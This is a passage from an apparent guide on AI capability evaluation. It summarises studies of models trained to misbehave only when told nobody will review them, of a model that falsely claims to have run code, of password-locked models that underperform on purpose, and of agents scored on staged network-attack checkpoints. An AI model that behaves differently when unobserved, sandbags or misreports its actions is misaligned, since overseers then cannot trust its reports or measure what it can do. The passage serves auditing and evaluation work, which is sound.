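A control makes it easier to judge whether a model has learned unusually fast. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, trained five models to misbehave only when the prompt said that nobody would review their answers. One of them stopped warning users about obvious dangers in that case. Ten prompting methods failed to distinguish these models from well-behaved controls. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on open examples of the bad behaviour, updating only 5 percent of the trainable weights. Each misbehaving model learned its own bad behaviour faster than its control did.

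The method also worked on a fault that nobody had deliberately introduced. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code when it hasn't. Updating 5 percent of the trainable weights produced 64 percent as much of this behaviour as updating all of them, but it produced neither of two other behaviours that an extensive search had failed to find in the model. The method depends on updating the right share of weights, because the models learned nothing when too few were updated and the differences disappeared when all of them were. Kane and colleagues studied behaviours that every model could produce but produced at different rates, so their results are only indirect evidence about missing latent steps. They also haven't compared the method with others in a realistic audit.

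Giving the model a hint takes less work than a test that changes its weights. If the score rises when the model is told to work out the intermediate answer first, without being given that answer, the model can do the step but normally skips it. In the birth-year question, first asking "Who was born in the same year as this person?" would split the problem into two single steps. If the score rises only when the hint includes the answer to that question, the model is failing at the latent step itself.

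These methods depend on good demonstrations. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt and Roger (2024) hid models' abilities behind a password and found that a few high-quality demonstrations were often enough to restore them. They warn that fine-tuning may be unreliable when nobody can supply such demonstrations. A model that deliberately underperforms can also produce the same scores as one that is stuck. Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) built password-protected models that behave this way to compare elicitation methods in *The Elicitation Game*.

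### Scoring milestones in agents

Agents work through many steps, and a single success rate doesn't show how far the failed attempts got. *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (2026) describes a test that divides each security challenge into checkpoints, such as identifying a service, recovering a password and gaining control of the machine, and scores agents by how many they complete. If many attempts stop just before the same checkpoint, the evaluator can do the equivalent of supplying z by starting the agent from a state in which that step is already complete.

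The checkpoints come from published solutions, and each challenge in the test has a single solution path. On a task with several routes, an agent could reach the goal and still miss checkpoints, or pass checkpoints on a route that doesn't reach the goal. Evaluators would need a separate checkpoint list for each known route, and those lists still wouldn't cover new routes.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports both complete successes and partial progress in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. In one test, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, a version of Claude Mythos Preview completed every step in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 did so in 3 of 10. AISI also plots the average number of steps completed, and the range between the best and worst attempts, against tokens used.

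An average can still be ambiguous. If an agent completes 16 of the 32 steps on average, every attempt may stop at the same difficult step, or half the attempts may finish while the others fail immediately. The range distinguishes these two cases, but a count of where each attempt stopped is more informative.

An agent may also stop because it runs out of tokens. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens in its network tests and found that performance would probably have kept improving with more. If an agent gets further with every increase in budget, it is probably running out of tokens. If it stops at the same step regardless of budget, it more likely lacks a needed ability.
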